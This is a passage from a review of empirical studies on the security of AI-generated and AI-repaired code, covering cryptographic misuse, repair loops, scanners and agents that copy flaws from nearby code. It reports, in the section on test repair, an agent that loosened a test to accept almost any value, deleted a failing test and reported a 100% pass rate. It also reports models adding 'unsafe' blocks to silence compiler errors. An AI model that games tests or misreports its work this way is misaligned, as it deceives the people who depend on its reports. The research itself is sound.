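Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, found that instructions helped far less. They wrote three versions of each of 150 Python cryptography tasks. The neutral version requested production-ready code, the secure version added good practice to follow, and the insecure version included bad advice, such as disabling certificate validation for compatibility. Across seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 74.2% of answers to the neutral prompts had at least one flaw. The secure prompts lowered this only to 71.7%, and the insecure ones raised it to 76.9%. The secure prompts often removed the particular flaw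 they warned about, but others remained.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers against a list of 58 flaws, some of them minor, such as keeping a password in memory longer than necessary. It was about 86% accurate on 210 answers that the researchers checked themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest flaw rate of the seven models, at 89.1%, while a small open model, Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, had the lowest, at 56.0%. This odd ranking may arise because stronger models tend to write longer programs, which give a judge more to flag. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the ranking because the same judge scored each model's answers to all three versions.

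### Rust code and the scanner that missed its faults

In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) tested AI-generated code in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many mistakes that other compilers let through. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for programs using AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, two methods that encrypt data and detect tampering. They used four styles of prompt and collected ten samples for each combination of model, method and prompt style, for a total of 240 programs.

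Only 56 of them (23.3%) compiled, and the three models did about equally well. The prompt mattered more. A short, plain request produced working code 35% of the time. When the prompt told the model to answer three questions about secure use before writing the code, the figure fell to 6.7%. Overall, the code most often failed because it called a function that does not exist.

Code that doesn't compile can't silently weaken security, because the developer can't run it. Of the 56 programs that compiled, the researchers' own scanner flagged 32 (57%). All 32 had the same medium-severity fault of crashing, rather than handling the error, when a cryptographic operation failed. An attacker could use this to stop the program by sending it damaged data, but not to read or forge messages. Only two programs had critical faults. One had its key written into the code, and the other reused a nonce, a number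 that must never repeat under the same key. Repeating it can reveal how two messages are related and may let an attacker forge new ones. So 2 of the 56 programs had faults that put confidentiality or integrity at risk, a far lower rate than in the Java studies.

The researchers also ran CodeQL, GitHub's general-purpose code scanner, on the 56 programs. It missed both critical faults and raised two false alarms, both on one program that created a nonce made of zeros and then, on the next line, filled it with secure random bytes. CodeQL flagged the zeros as a fixed value because it did not connect the two lines. The program that reused a nonce had generated it securely, and each line looked normal by itself. To find that fault, a scanner needs a rule that every encryption requires a fresh nonce, and the rules the researchers ran included no such rule.

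Elsayed and colleagues wrote their scanner for the faults they expected to find, so it had an advantage over CodeQL here. Their scanner still missed 4 of the 18 faults in a separate set of test cases. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because the researchers set the models' randomness to zero, so ten answers to the same prompt may have been almost identical.

### Forum answers compared with model answers

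If models had simply learned their coding practices from Stack Overflow, their code should resemble its answers. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (Rashidi, 2026) used automatic pattern searches to compare 117 code samples from the site with 411 from nine open models on the same set of tasks.

The models did better than the human answers on several old faults. All of their password-storage programs used a strong hash function, compared with 17% of the human answers. They verified the signatures on login tokens 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the human answers. None of them switched off protection against cross-site request forgery, something the accepted forum answers described earlier often did. But 36% of the models' programs had a secret written into the code where the search looked for one, and none of the human answers did.

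The sample of human answers is small, with only six on password storage, and Rashidi notes that some popular answers are older than today's security defaults. The difference in hard-coded secrets may also be due only to format, since forum answers are often fragments that can leave the secret out, while the researcher asked the models for complete programs. Even so, the results suggest that models don't merely repeat the forum, probably because their developers have trained them to avoid some of its best-known mistakes.

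### A shared internal direction for safer choices

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) searched models' internals for the difference between a secure and an insecure choice. The team, which overlaps with the one that tested GPT-5.5, built 48,000 matched pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The programs in each pair do the same job but differ in one decision, such as whether the key is random or fixed, or whether the hash is SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1. The pairs cover ten types of cryptographic misuse but not certificate checks.

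A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each of its layers. The researchers ran both programs of a pair through a model and averaged each program's activations at one chosen layer. They then subtracted the insecure program's average from the secure one's to get what they call a repair vector, which has a direction and a length. They repeated this with five open models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

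The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Repairs of the same type in different programming languages had an average cosine between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the model. Repairs of different types in the same language averaged only 0.10 to 0.13. So replacing a fixed key with a random one changes the activations in a similar way in Python and Java, but that change has little in common with the one produced by replacing SHA-1.

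The small overlap between types turned out to be useful. The researchers' method, CrypSteer, first scales all the repair vectors to the same length, because the longest would otherwise dominate. It then finds one direction that agrees with repairs across as many misuse types as possible. While the model writes new code, CrypSteer adds this direction to its activations at each step:

`h' = h + ασv`

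Here `h` is the current list of activations, `v` is the shared direction, `σ` measures how much the model's activations vary between programs, and `α` sets the strength. The prompt and the model's weights stay the same.

At a strength of 1, the share of answers with the secure choice rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points across the five models. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, going from 62.08% to 77.08%. Reversing the direction lowered its rate to 33.22%, which is good evidence that the direction affects the choice. The share of answers that were both secure and structurally valid rose less, by 2.32 to 9.67 points, and doubling the strength lowered this share in four of the models.

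CrypSteer also worked on types of misuse that the researchers had left out when calculating the direction, with gains of 3.87 to 13.20 points. This suggests that the models represent something common to many secure choices, not only separate facts about keys, modes and hash functions. The common part is modest, since the average cosine between the shared direction and repairs held out for testing was only about 0.33.

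The steering supplied no documentation, so the models must already have been able to write many of the safer versions. This is consistent with GPT-5.5's response to a one-line instruction. The direction could partly reflect something that correlates with security in these pairs, such as a preference for newer algorithms, so the result does not show that a model detects when its unsteered answer is insecure. Lu and colleagues have also not tested the steering on larger models or on code in large projects.

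### Programmers working with an assistant

Programmers may notice and fix insecure code that an assistant gives them, so some researchers have studied the two working together. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 participants an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and had 14 others work without one. Most participants were students, and all could search the web.

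In one task, participants wrote two Python functions, one to encrypt a string with a given key and one to decrypt it. Of the participants with the assistant, 67% wrote correct code and 21% wrote code that was both correct and secure, compared with 79% and 43% of those without it. About half of the assisted solutions were plainly insecure, compared with two of the 14 unassisted ones. Some assisted participants used trivial ciphers, such as one that replaces each letter with another.

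Another participant received code that used AES in a mode that produces an authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. The code encrypted the message properly but did not return the tag. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code without it.

On all five tasks the researchers analysed, participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, assisted participants rated its security 3.5 on average and unassisted participants rated it 2.0, but the comparison is unreliable because only two unassisted participants had insecure answers. The frequently cited main result for the encryption task was statistically significant in a simple comparison. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, however, it missed the stricter threshold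 they had set because they were running several tests.

Schneier (2024), in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, accepted the finding for "today's programmers using today's AI assistants" but said nobody could know what would be true a few months later. A later experiment supports his caution. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional Java developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o and another without AI.

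Copilot made the developers faster and more successful. In a task to open a TLS connection, everyone's code worked, but developers with Copilot took 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 for those without it. In a harder task using Google OAuth, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security. No solution in either group met all the researchers' criteria, and none of the 44 TLS solutions checked the server's name. They used JSSE, the library in which Georgiev and colleagues had found, 14 years earlier, a name check that was silently skipped.

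The criteria were strict. For instance, code that left the choice of TLS version to Java counted as a misuse, even though the default may be safe on an up-to-date system. But the missing name check is a real vulnerability, and only four of the 44 participants said that their TLS solution was insecure. Copilot had no significant effect on these ratings, so the experiment confirms that programmers are overconfident about security code but doesn't show that the assistant makes them more so.

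The results of earlier experiments also conflict. Mousavi and colleagues cite one by Sandoval and colleagues, in which students using Codex introduced at most 10% more critical security bugs, and one by Asare and colleagues, in which Copilot improved security only on the more complex problems.

Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot, although the researchers had told all of them that security would be assessed. This matters if assistants need to be asked for secure code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which draws on interviews with 15 professional engineers and observations of them at work, describes assistants that left security incomplete unless the engineers directed them otherwise.

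### No error to get past and no work report

None of these experiments tested whether seeing an error pushes a model toward a less secure choice. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, each model wrote one program without receiving any compiler errors or results, and Lu and colleagues say their findings apply only to such first attempts. In the Rust study, the models were not asked to fix the 184 programs that did not compile, whereas a coding agent would have gone on to edit them.

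The developers using Copilot could run their code, but the researchers had added the test server's certificate to the trusted list on every machine. The default check therefore succeeded, and developers who used it should not have seen the certificate error from the invoice example. Three of the 44 accepted all certificates anyway. The misuse rates in all these studies reflect a tendency to write weak code when no protection stops the code from running, so they don't measure how often a model would remove a working protection to clear an error.

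The researchers did not count disclosures either. GPT-4 sometimes used MD5 in its code while recommending the stronger SHA-256 in the accompanying text. In 2024, Mousavi and colleagues scored only the code, reasoning that many developers would copy it and ignore the text. The judge in *CIPHER* received only code and was instructed to ignore comments.

The Copilot logs contain one clear disclosure of weakened security. A developer told Copilot to act as a security expert and write the TLS connection. Copilot wrote code that accepted every certificate, but advised replacing that part with "a proper implementation for production use". When the developer asked it to check the code again for security, Copilot restored proper certificate validation.

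## Experiments on repair: are protections lost while errors are fixed?

Unlike the single-answer tests, repair experiments give the model a reason to edit code. Researchers present code together with an error, a failed test or a request, let the model write a new version, and compare the protections before and after. If a protection disappears between two versions, they know which edit removed it, but not whether the model removed it to make the code run or lost it by accident while rewriting something else.

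### Repairing cloud configuration

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It studies Terraform, a language for describing cloud systems. A company lists the resources it wants, such as storage, servers, networks and permissions, in text files, and Terraform creates them. If a line is missing, a storage bucket (a container for files) may be unencrypted or a network open to strangers, but the system will still work.

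The researchers gave models 458 descriptions of systems to build on Amazon's cloud. Terraform's validator checked each answer for syntax errors, and the security scanner Checkov tested it against rules such as "this bucket is encrypted". A loop then sent the model a summary of the errors, and the model wrote a new version, up to five times. A timeline is one description's run through this loop, and a transition is a step from one version to the next. The data cover 5,968 timelines and 4,440 transitions with Checkov results for both versions.

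Unlike an agent that is only trying to get code running, this loop reported security failures as well as syntax errors, and its prompts asked for secure configurations from the start. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, date from 2024, and Agyekum and Santos note that newer ones may be better at preserving checks that already pass.

On average, repair made the configurations more secure. They passed 73.2% of the checks at first and 83.1% after the third repair. Earlier studies of repair loops reported the best score reached so far, which can never fall and so doesn't show any protection lost along the way. To find these losses, Agyekum and Santos followed 30 individual checks from version to version.

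### Two ways to count a lost protection

A security regression is a security check that passed before an edit and fails after it. For a check `c` and consecutive versions `i` and `i+1`, the definition is:

`c ∈ PASSED(i)` and `c ∈ FAILED(i+1)`

A single check applies to every resource of its kind, so it can be among both the passes and the failures for the same version. Agyekum and Santos give an example with two buckets that are both encrypted in version `i`. The model restructures the file, and in version `i+1` one bucket fails the encryption check while the other still passes. Their standard count records a regression because the check was among the passes before and is among the failures now. Their strict count doesn't, because it requires that the check only passed before and only fails after.

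| Encrypted before the edit | Encrypted after the edit | Standard count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buckets | Neither | Regression | Regression |
| Both buckets | One | Regression | No regression |
| One bucket | The same one | Regression | No regression |

Under the same definitions, the standard count records a regression in the last row even though the edit changed nothing. This happens because the check passed for one bucket in the old version and failed for the other bucket in the new version.

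At least one regression occurred in 13.8% of timelines by the standard count and 3.3% by the strict count. Agyekum and Santos attribute most of the difference to false alarms of this kind and treat 3.3% as the figure they can defend. But the strict count also discards cases like the one in the middle row, where a bucket did lose its encryption. They did not separate these from the false alarms, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two figures.

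The standard and strict counts can lead to opposite conclusions. In runs where the models also received reference material, Mistral regressed in 33% to 41% of timelines and Gemini in 2% to 5% by the standard count, but neither regressed in any timeline by the strict count. Mistral tended to rewrite whole blocks and produce more resources, which led to more mixed results that the standard count flags. The overall strict rate of 3.3% is therefore an average of zero in these runs and 4% to 6% in the others.

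Rates per timeline also understate the risk of a single repair, because they include timelines in which no regression could be detected. There are fewer transitions than timelines, so at least 1,528 timelines had no pair of scanned versions to compare. Per transition, the regression rate was 24.8% by the standard count and 5.2% by the strict one. In 36.6% of the regressions in the standard count, the check passed again later in the same timeline, usually after the next repair.

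### Rewriting lost more than deleting

Agyekum and Santos used a program to compare the two versions in each transition with a regression and assign a cause.

| Cause | Standard count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|
| The model added, removed or renamed resources | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| A small edit changed the result of a check | 15.5% | 19.9% |
| The model deleted a security setting | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Unclassified | 1.9% | 3.5% |

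Deleting a security setting is the closest of these to switching off a check. The 3.6% is probably too low because the program looked for restructuring first, so an edit that reorganised several resources and also deleted an encryption setting counted only as restructuring. Nobody checked the program's labels by hand.

Even so, the large share for restructuring suggests that most losses were side effects of the model reorganising the file to fix one problem and leaving out settings from the old version. Transitions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. The loop's feedback also didn't include the checks that the previous version had passed, so the model had no list of what to preserve.

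Human programmers also lose protections this way. Agyekum and Santos cite a study by Braz and colleagues of 78 vulnerabilities that bug fixes had introduced at Mozilla. According to *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), patches by Meta's Llama 3.3 introduced substantially more new vulnerabilities than the developers' own patches for the same issues.

### Did fixing a syntax error cost security?

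Fixing invalid syntax is the closest this experiment comes to getting code to run, because nobody can deploy a configuration with invalid syntax. Agyekum and Santos compared 1,449 transitions that made the syntax valid with 2,991 in which it was already valid. By the standard count, 28.1% of the syntax repairs had a regression, compared with 23.3% of the other transitions, a statistically significant difference. By the strict count, the difference did not meet the significance threshold they had set to account for running several tests.

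Comparing whole timelines gives the opposite result. Of the timelines that never had a syntax error, 20.8% had a regression, compared with 12.1% of those that did. One likely reason is that timelines without syntax errors had more pairs of versions to compare. Agyekum and Santos also suggest that a model that receives only security complaints may rewrite valid code more aggressively.

The evidence that models gave up protection to make a configuration valid is weak. The difference was only about five percentage points and depended on the looser count. The researchers also did not assign syntax errors at random, so the files with errors may have differed in other ways.

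Translation into Rust gives a more direct example. Rust's compiler rejects code that might misuse memory, unless the programmer marks it `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler cannot verify. *AdaTrans* (2026), on translating C programs into Rust, describes models that frequently respond to a compiler error by adding `unsafe` blocks or raw pointers. This removes the error but gives up the memory safety that was the reason for translating the program. *Heimdall* (2026) describes the same pattern in translations of small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The translations compiled and passed the kernel's safety check, but still used unsafe workarounds by default. The original C code did not have Rust's guarantee either, so these translations failed to add a protection that the task called for.

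Models can also weaken the test instead of the program. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent repairing failing software tests. One test required a value to equal 5, and on its fourth attempt the agent changed the test to accept almost any value. In another case, it removed a test that kept failing, and its final report showed a 100% pass rate. Neither test concerned security, but an agent could edit a security test just as easily.

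### Asking for improvements when nothing is broken

Other researchers have asked models to repeatedly improve code that already works. Because the code has no error to fix, these experiments show how much security it loses through editing alone.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o revise each program ten times, with each answer becoming the input to the next request. In separate runs, they asked for speed, new features, better security, or just a better program.

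Shukla and colleagues report 37.6% more critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, so the increase must be relative to a later version, probably the first revision. The average number of vulnerabilities of all severities rose more steeply, from 2.1 per program in the first rounds to 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

Some of these changes removed working protections. In one run, GPT-4o was asked to make the code faster and began by removing a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing outside its allotted memory. In another, it was asked only to improve the code, and it simplified some database code and dropped the mechanism that keeps user input from being executed as a command. Requests for new features led to 158 of the 387 vulnerabilities, and requests for better security led to 38. Shukla and colleagues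 point out that no person reviewed the code between rounds, which makes the experiment close to a worst case.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs, each with its own tests. They had each model revise every program over ten rounds for each of four kinds of request, which made 96 chains of edits per model. Semgrep, a code scanner, found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of GPT-4o's chains. The share was 52.8% when the requests were for features and 28.6% when they were for better security.

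That headline figure includes findings of every severity. When Chen and colleagues tested three other models and counted only critical and high-severity findings, far fewer chains got worse: 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The drop suggests that many of GPT-4o's extra findings were minor. It doesn't show that newer models are safer, because both the models and the severities counted changed.

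A later agent also did worse when a task came in stages. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) tested the coding tool Aider with GPT-5. When Aider received the whole task at once, it produced code that was both correct and secure in 53% of cases. When later requests extended the program, the rate fell to 25.7%. Some of that drop may be due to code that stopped working rather than code that became insecure.

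### How a scanner could make hidden losses worse

One remedy is to scan every edit and reject those that add vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-Nano, using Semgrep to scan the edits. They measured the result both with Semgrep and with a separate review by Claude Opus 4.5 for problems that scanners miss, such as deleted validation code. The table gives the share of chains that ended less secure by each measure.

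| Rule for accepting an edit | Worse by scanner | Worse by model review |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner finds nothing new | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests pass and scanner finds nothing new | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS method | 0.0% | 2.1% |

When the scanner was used to accept or reject changes, its own count showed no problems, but hidden losses of protections rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. This kind of scanner searches for known dangerous patterns, so it misses a deleted safeguard if the deletion leaves no such pattern behind.

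In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the model to simplify a program that handles database queries, and the model deletes the function `validate_user_input`. The scanner reports nothing because the queries still use a safe format, but the program no longer checks the input separately. In another, the user asks for better performance, and the model replaces specific error handling with an empty block that discards every error. In a third, the user asks for an administrator shortcut, and the model adds a path that bypasses the permission checks.

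This explains why a scanner misses such losses, but not why adding one would cause more of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites. Their figures don't support larger rewrites, since the model changed about 71,000 lines in total with the scanner and 72,000 without it. Another possibility is that the gate rejects edits with faults the scanner detects and the model tries again, so the accepted edits may include more with faults it can't detect.

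The increase may also be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 96 chains per rule, which would mean 20 chains got worse with the scanner and 12 without it. When edits had to pass both the scanner and the tests, hidden losses were no higher than with no gate. The measure depends on another model's judgement, although the researchers confirmed the three examples by hand.

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the researchers' own method, lists a program's safeguards, such as validation functions and permission checks, then rejects edits that remove them. It reduced hidden losses of protection to 2.1%, but the model completed only 77% of the requested changes.

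Scanner feedback did help in a later experiment. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, had GPT-5.4-mini revise programs over five rounds, then ran functional and security tests hidden from the model. Feedback from the CodeQL scanner raised the share of programs that passed both by 6.7 percentage points. When a language model judged the source code instead, the share it rated secure rose by 16 points by the end, but the hidden tests showed no improvement. The researchers' own method, which attacks the running program and reports what happened, produced a gain of 25.2 points.

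Repair can also preserve protections when the feedback includes security tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, compared repair methods on identical starting code, allowing at most two revisions. When the model received a short, organised report of failed functional and security tests, it repaired 80 programs and broke none that had worked securely. With the raw test output, it repaired 83 and broke three. Some programs passed every visible test but failed hidden ones, and the loop never revised these because it had no failure to report.

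### Patches that pass their tests and stay insecure

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined the code agents produce when asked to fix a security problem. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, some asking for a secure version of insecure code and others for a patch for a known vulnerability in a real project. After discarding runs with no usable output, they had 1,030 traces, each recording one system's work on one task. They checked every result at four levels.

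- Level 0: the code has valid syntax.
- Level 1: it passes the available functional checks, including any tests.
- Level 2: Bandit, a scanner for Python, reports no high-severity problem.
- Level 3: a scoring formula finds little sign that an attacker could exploit the code, for example user input in the same program as a dangerous command.

A result that passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3 was a candidate "silent failure". There were 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170. In 39 of these, the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence.

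Bai and colleagues sorted the 170 failures into three groups. In the 82 cases of omission, the agent did not add a protection the task required. Often it renamed variables or added a length check but left the dangerous call in place. In the 52 cases of introduction, the agent created a new weakness, such as a secret key written into the code. In the 36 cases of inadequacy, the agent tried to add a defence, but an attacker could get around it.

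Repair made code less secure only in the introduction group, whose 52 cases are about 5% of the traces. In the other groups, the agent mostly failed to remove a weakness that was already there. The 5% isn't an estimate of how often agents weaken code during repair, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures.

In this study, "silent" means that tests did not detect the weakness. Bai and colleagues did not measure whether the agents told the user about the weakness that remained. Studies of real use address that question by comparing agents' reports with their logs. Four of the systems divided the work among several agents, often including a reviewer, but the reviewer rarely flagged the problem in the confirmed cases.

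All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. On 26 tasks, at least three systems left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. This overlap may come from the shared model or from the shared tasks and prompts, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents would do.

### Programs written to pass functional tests

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more recent models and attacked the finished programs. They had 15 models, all working inside Claude Code, write software for four network jobs: looking up internet addresses (DNS), reassembling fragmented data, forwarding web requests over HTTP, and applying firewall rules.

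Each model wrote programs under three conditions. In the first, it had a single attempt and could not run its code. In the second, it could run a small set of functional tests, none of which contained an attack. The researchers' system then returned any remaining failures for up to three rounds of repair. In the third, it had the same tests and a full security specification.

One model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote less secure HTTP programs when it had tests. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time without tests, 42% with them, and 25% again with the security specification added. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent repairing code to pass tests can introduce a weakness into that code, because the tests check only whether the code works. However, each condition had at most twelve attack runs, so the increase amounts to about two more successful attacks.

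The difference is much larger for Kimi-2.6. Without tests, at most 9% of attacks on any model's fragment programs succeeded. With tests, Kimi-2.6's three programs passed all of them, but 22 of 25 attacks succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, even though the instructions listed the overlap rule. Attackers use overlaps to make two systems reassemble the same data differently. When given the full security specification, Kimi-2.6 wrote an overlap check, and only two attacks succeeded across its three programs.

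These two models were exceptions. The median success rate of the attacks hardly changed when models received tests. It went from 24% to 26% for DNS and from 2% to 0% for fragments, and it stayed at 0% for HTTP and the firewall.

The experiment also doesn't show a repair removing a protection. Every program written with tests passed them all the first time the researchers' system ran them, so the system never sent a failure back to an agent. The agents could have run the tests and repaired their code before that, but Li and colleagues compared finished programs, each written from scratch, not successive versions of one program.

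Another DNS result shows that functional tests can miss a required protection. DNS software stores answers for a limited time, and the specification set a maximum so that an attacker could not plant a false answer that lasted for years. The tests checked that stored answers expired, but not that the program enforced the maximum. Seven models wrote programs that accepted any duration. When the same models played the role of the DNS server in conversation, six of the seven enforced the maximum.

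A model may name a protection and still leave it out of its code. Li and colleagues asked 14 models which security checks DNS software needs, and 13 named one that makes forged answers harder to pass off as real. None of the 42 programs written with the original specification included it. After the researchers added the requirement to the specification, the attack that this check guards against succeeded 34% of the time, down from 100%. Later experiments on agents tested whether models recognise such flaws in their own code.

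### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What prompted the edits | What counted as worse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agyekum and Santos | Syntax errors and failed security checks | A check that had passed now failed | 3.3% or 13.8% of timelines |
| Shukla and colleagues | Requests for improvements | More critical vulnerabilities | 37.6% more after five rounds |
| Chen and colleagues | Requests for improvements | More scanner findings after ten rounds than at the start | 43.7% of GPT-4o chains |
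| Bai and colleagues | Insecure code or a known vulnerability | Passed functional checks but was insecure | 170 of 1,030 traces, 52 of them with a new weakness |
| Li and colleagues | Functional tests | An attack succeeded | Little change for the median model |

The percentages measure different things. The 37.6% is the growth in the number of vulnerabilities, so a few programs that got much worse could produce it. The 43.7% is a share of chains, and a chain with one additional minor finding counts as much as a chain with ten serious ones. The 43.7% is also based only on the first and last versions, whereas Agyekum and Santos count a protection that the model lost and later restored.

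The results also depend on the starting code. Shukla and colleagues began with programs that had no known vulnerabilities, so their tools could detect only declines in security. Bai and colleagues mostly began with insecure code, which is why omissions outnumber new weaknesses in their results.

The requests differed as well. Asking for features ten times produces a lot of new code, which can have new faults even if the model removes nothing, whereas fixing a syntax error may take one line. The cloud experiment also stopped after five repairs, or sooner if every check passed, and its feedback gave the model a chance to restore lost protections.

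Only two of these comparisons vary something like the pressure to make code run. Agyekum and Santos compare repairs that fixed the syntax with other repairs, and Li and colleagues compare programs written with and without tests. In both, the typical effect was small or absent, although it can be large for a particular model and task, as it was for Kimi-2.6's fragment programs. There is much stronger evidence that protections disappear during editing in general, particularly when the model rewrites a lot of code and the feedback it receives contains nothing about what the old version protected.

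## Experiments on agents: security against other demands

Li and colleagues found with DNS software that models can name a protection and still leave it out of their code, so ignorance alone can't explain the omission. It may be a tradeoff, in which the model prioritizes something else, such as passing the tests, matching the surrounding code or making the program fast. The model may also fail to apply its knowledge without gaining anything in exchange, which isn't a tradeoff.

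### Knowledge that doesn't reach the code

In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about secure coding by turning 456 rules from two standard catalogues of secure coding practice into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what each rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. Current models scored far above chance, but their clearest weakness was explaining why breaking low-level C and C++ rules causes harm.

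Models that scored higher on the quiz also tended to write code that was both working and secure, so knowledge matters. Patir and colleagues report that the models' code still lagged behind their knowledge, but the size of that gap is hard to interpret because quiz scores and the results of attacks on a program have no common scale.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) made a more direct comparison by testing models on their own flawed code. They used a theorem prover to find inputs that would trigger a fault in model-written programs. They then returned 89 of these programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. This figure may overstate how well the models detect vulnerabilities, because they reviewed only flawed programs, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.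 The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old by current standards.

A model can mention security in its reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, and still write insecure code. *SecReason* (2026) examined programs for which the model's reasoning contained security terms. Between 5.4% and 61.1% of these programs failed security tests, depending on the model and the benchmark.

### The same task in secure and insecure surroundings

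A coding agent that adds a function to an existing project usually reads similar code first. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether agents repeat flaws from that code in what they write (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026). They gave agents identical tasks in versions of a project that differed only in how secure the related code was.

The researchers took 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card library OpenSC. Each task involved code that had once contained a known memory-safety flaw, such as a missing bounds check. They deleted this code and described what it should do, without mentioning the flaw. They then prepared two copies of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere had the necessary safety checks and one in which it didn't. After the agent had written the missing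 code, they built the program and gave it an input known to trigger the original flaw. A crash meant that the agent had recreated the flaw.

A more tightly controlled experiment used another 96 tasks. In each, the agent had to write a new web backend, the part of a website that runs on the server, in a folder beside up to five finished ones. The new backend did not depend on the existing ones. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every existing backend, and also ran each task without any. They checked the new backends with functional tests and real attacks.

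The measure in both experiments was the rate of correct and secure solutions:

`pass_sec(C) = E_t E_y [ ∏_v pass_t(y) × sec_t,v(y) ]`

`C` is the version of the surrounding code, `t` is a task, `y` is one attempt at it, and `v` is a type of vulnerability. `pass` is 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. `sec` is 1 if the tests find no vulnerability of that type and 0 if they do. `∏` multiplies the `sec` values for all the types, so an attempt scores 0 if the tests find any vulnerability. `E` is the average over attempts and tasks. The effect of the surrounding code is the average when that code is secure minus the average when it is insecure.

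"Correct" is a weak standard in the C/C++ tasks, where it means only that the project compiled. The web applications had to pass functional tests.

### A small effect in web backends and a large one in C and C++

In the web tasks, insecure neighbours lowered the correct-and-secure rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points. The rate was therefore 7.8 points lower with insecure neighbours than with secure ones. In the C/C++ tasks, the rate was on average 35.4 points lower in insecure surroundings than in secure ones.

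The C/C++ effect is still far larger, probably because an agent has to read the surrounding code to fill a gap in an existing project, but could ignore the neighbouring web applications. The researchers also chose C/C++ tasks with closely similar code elsewhere in the project. All five agents tested did worse when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% to 42%.

The agents mostly copied particular flaws rather than becoming careless in general. When the neighbours' types of flaws didn't apply to the new application, the effect was small and inconsistent.

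Sun and colleagues also added short instructions to the tasks. The table shows the difference between the rates in secure and insecure surroundings for the C/C++ tasks.

| Added instruction | Gap, from the least to the most affected agent |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practice | 11 to 32 points |

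A request to follow the existing style, which developers often make, therefore increased the copying. Warnings reduced the copying but did not stop it. With the reminder about best practice, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure.

In the web tasks, agents warned about bugs also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them identify the flawed parts.

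### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

The researchers then returned to C/C++ solutions that had recreated the flaw in insecure surroundings. They continued each conversation in two separate copies, asking the agent in one to review its code for bugs and in the other to explain why it had written the code that way. They counted a review only if it identified the specific flaw, not if it gave a general security warning.

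| Agent | Identified the flaw when asked about bugs | Attributed the code to a similarly flawed place | Warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

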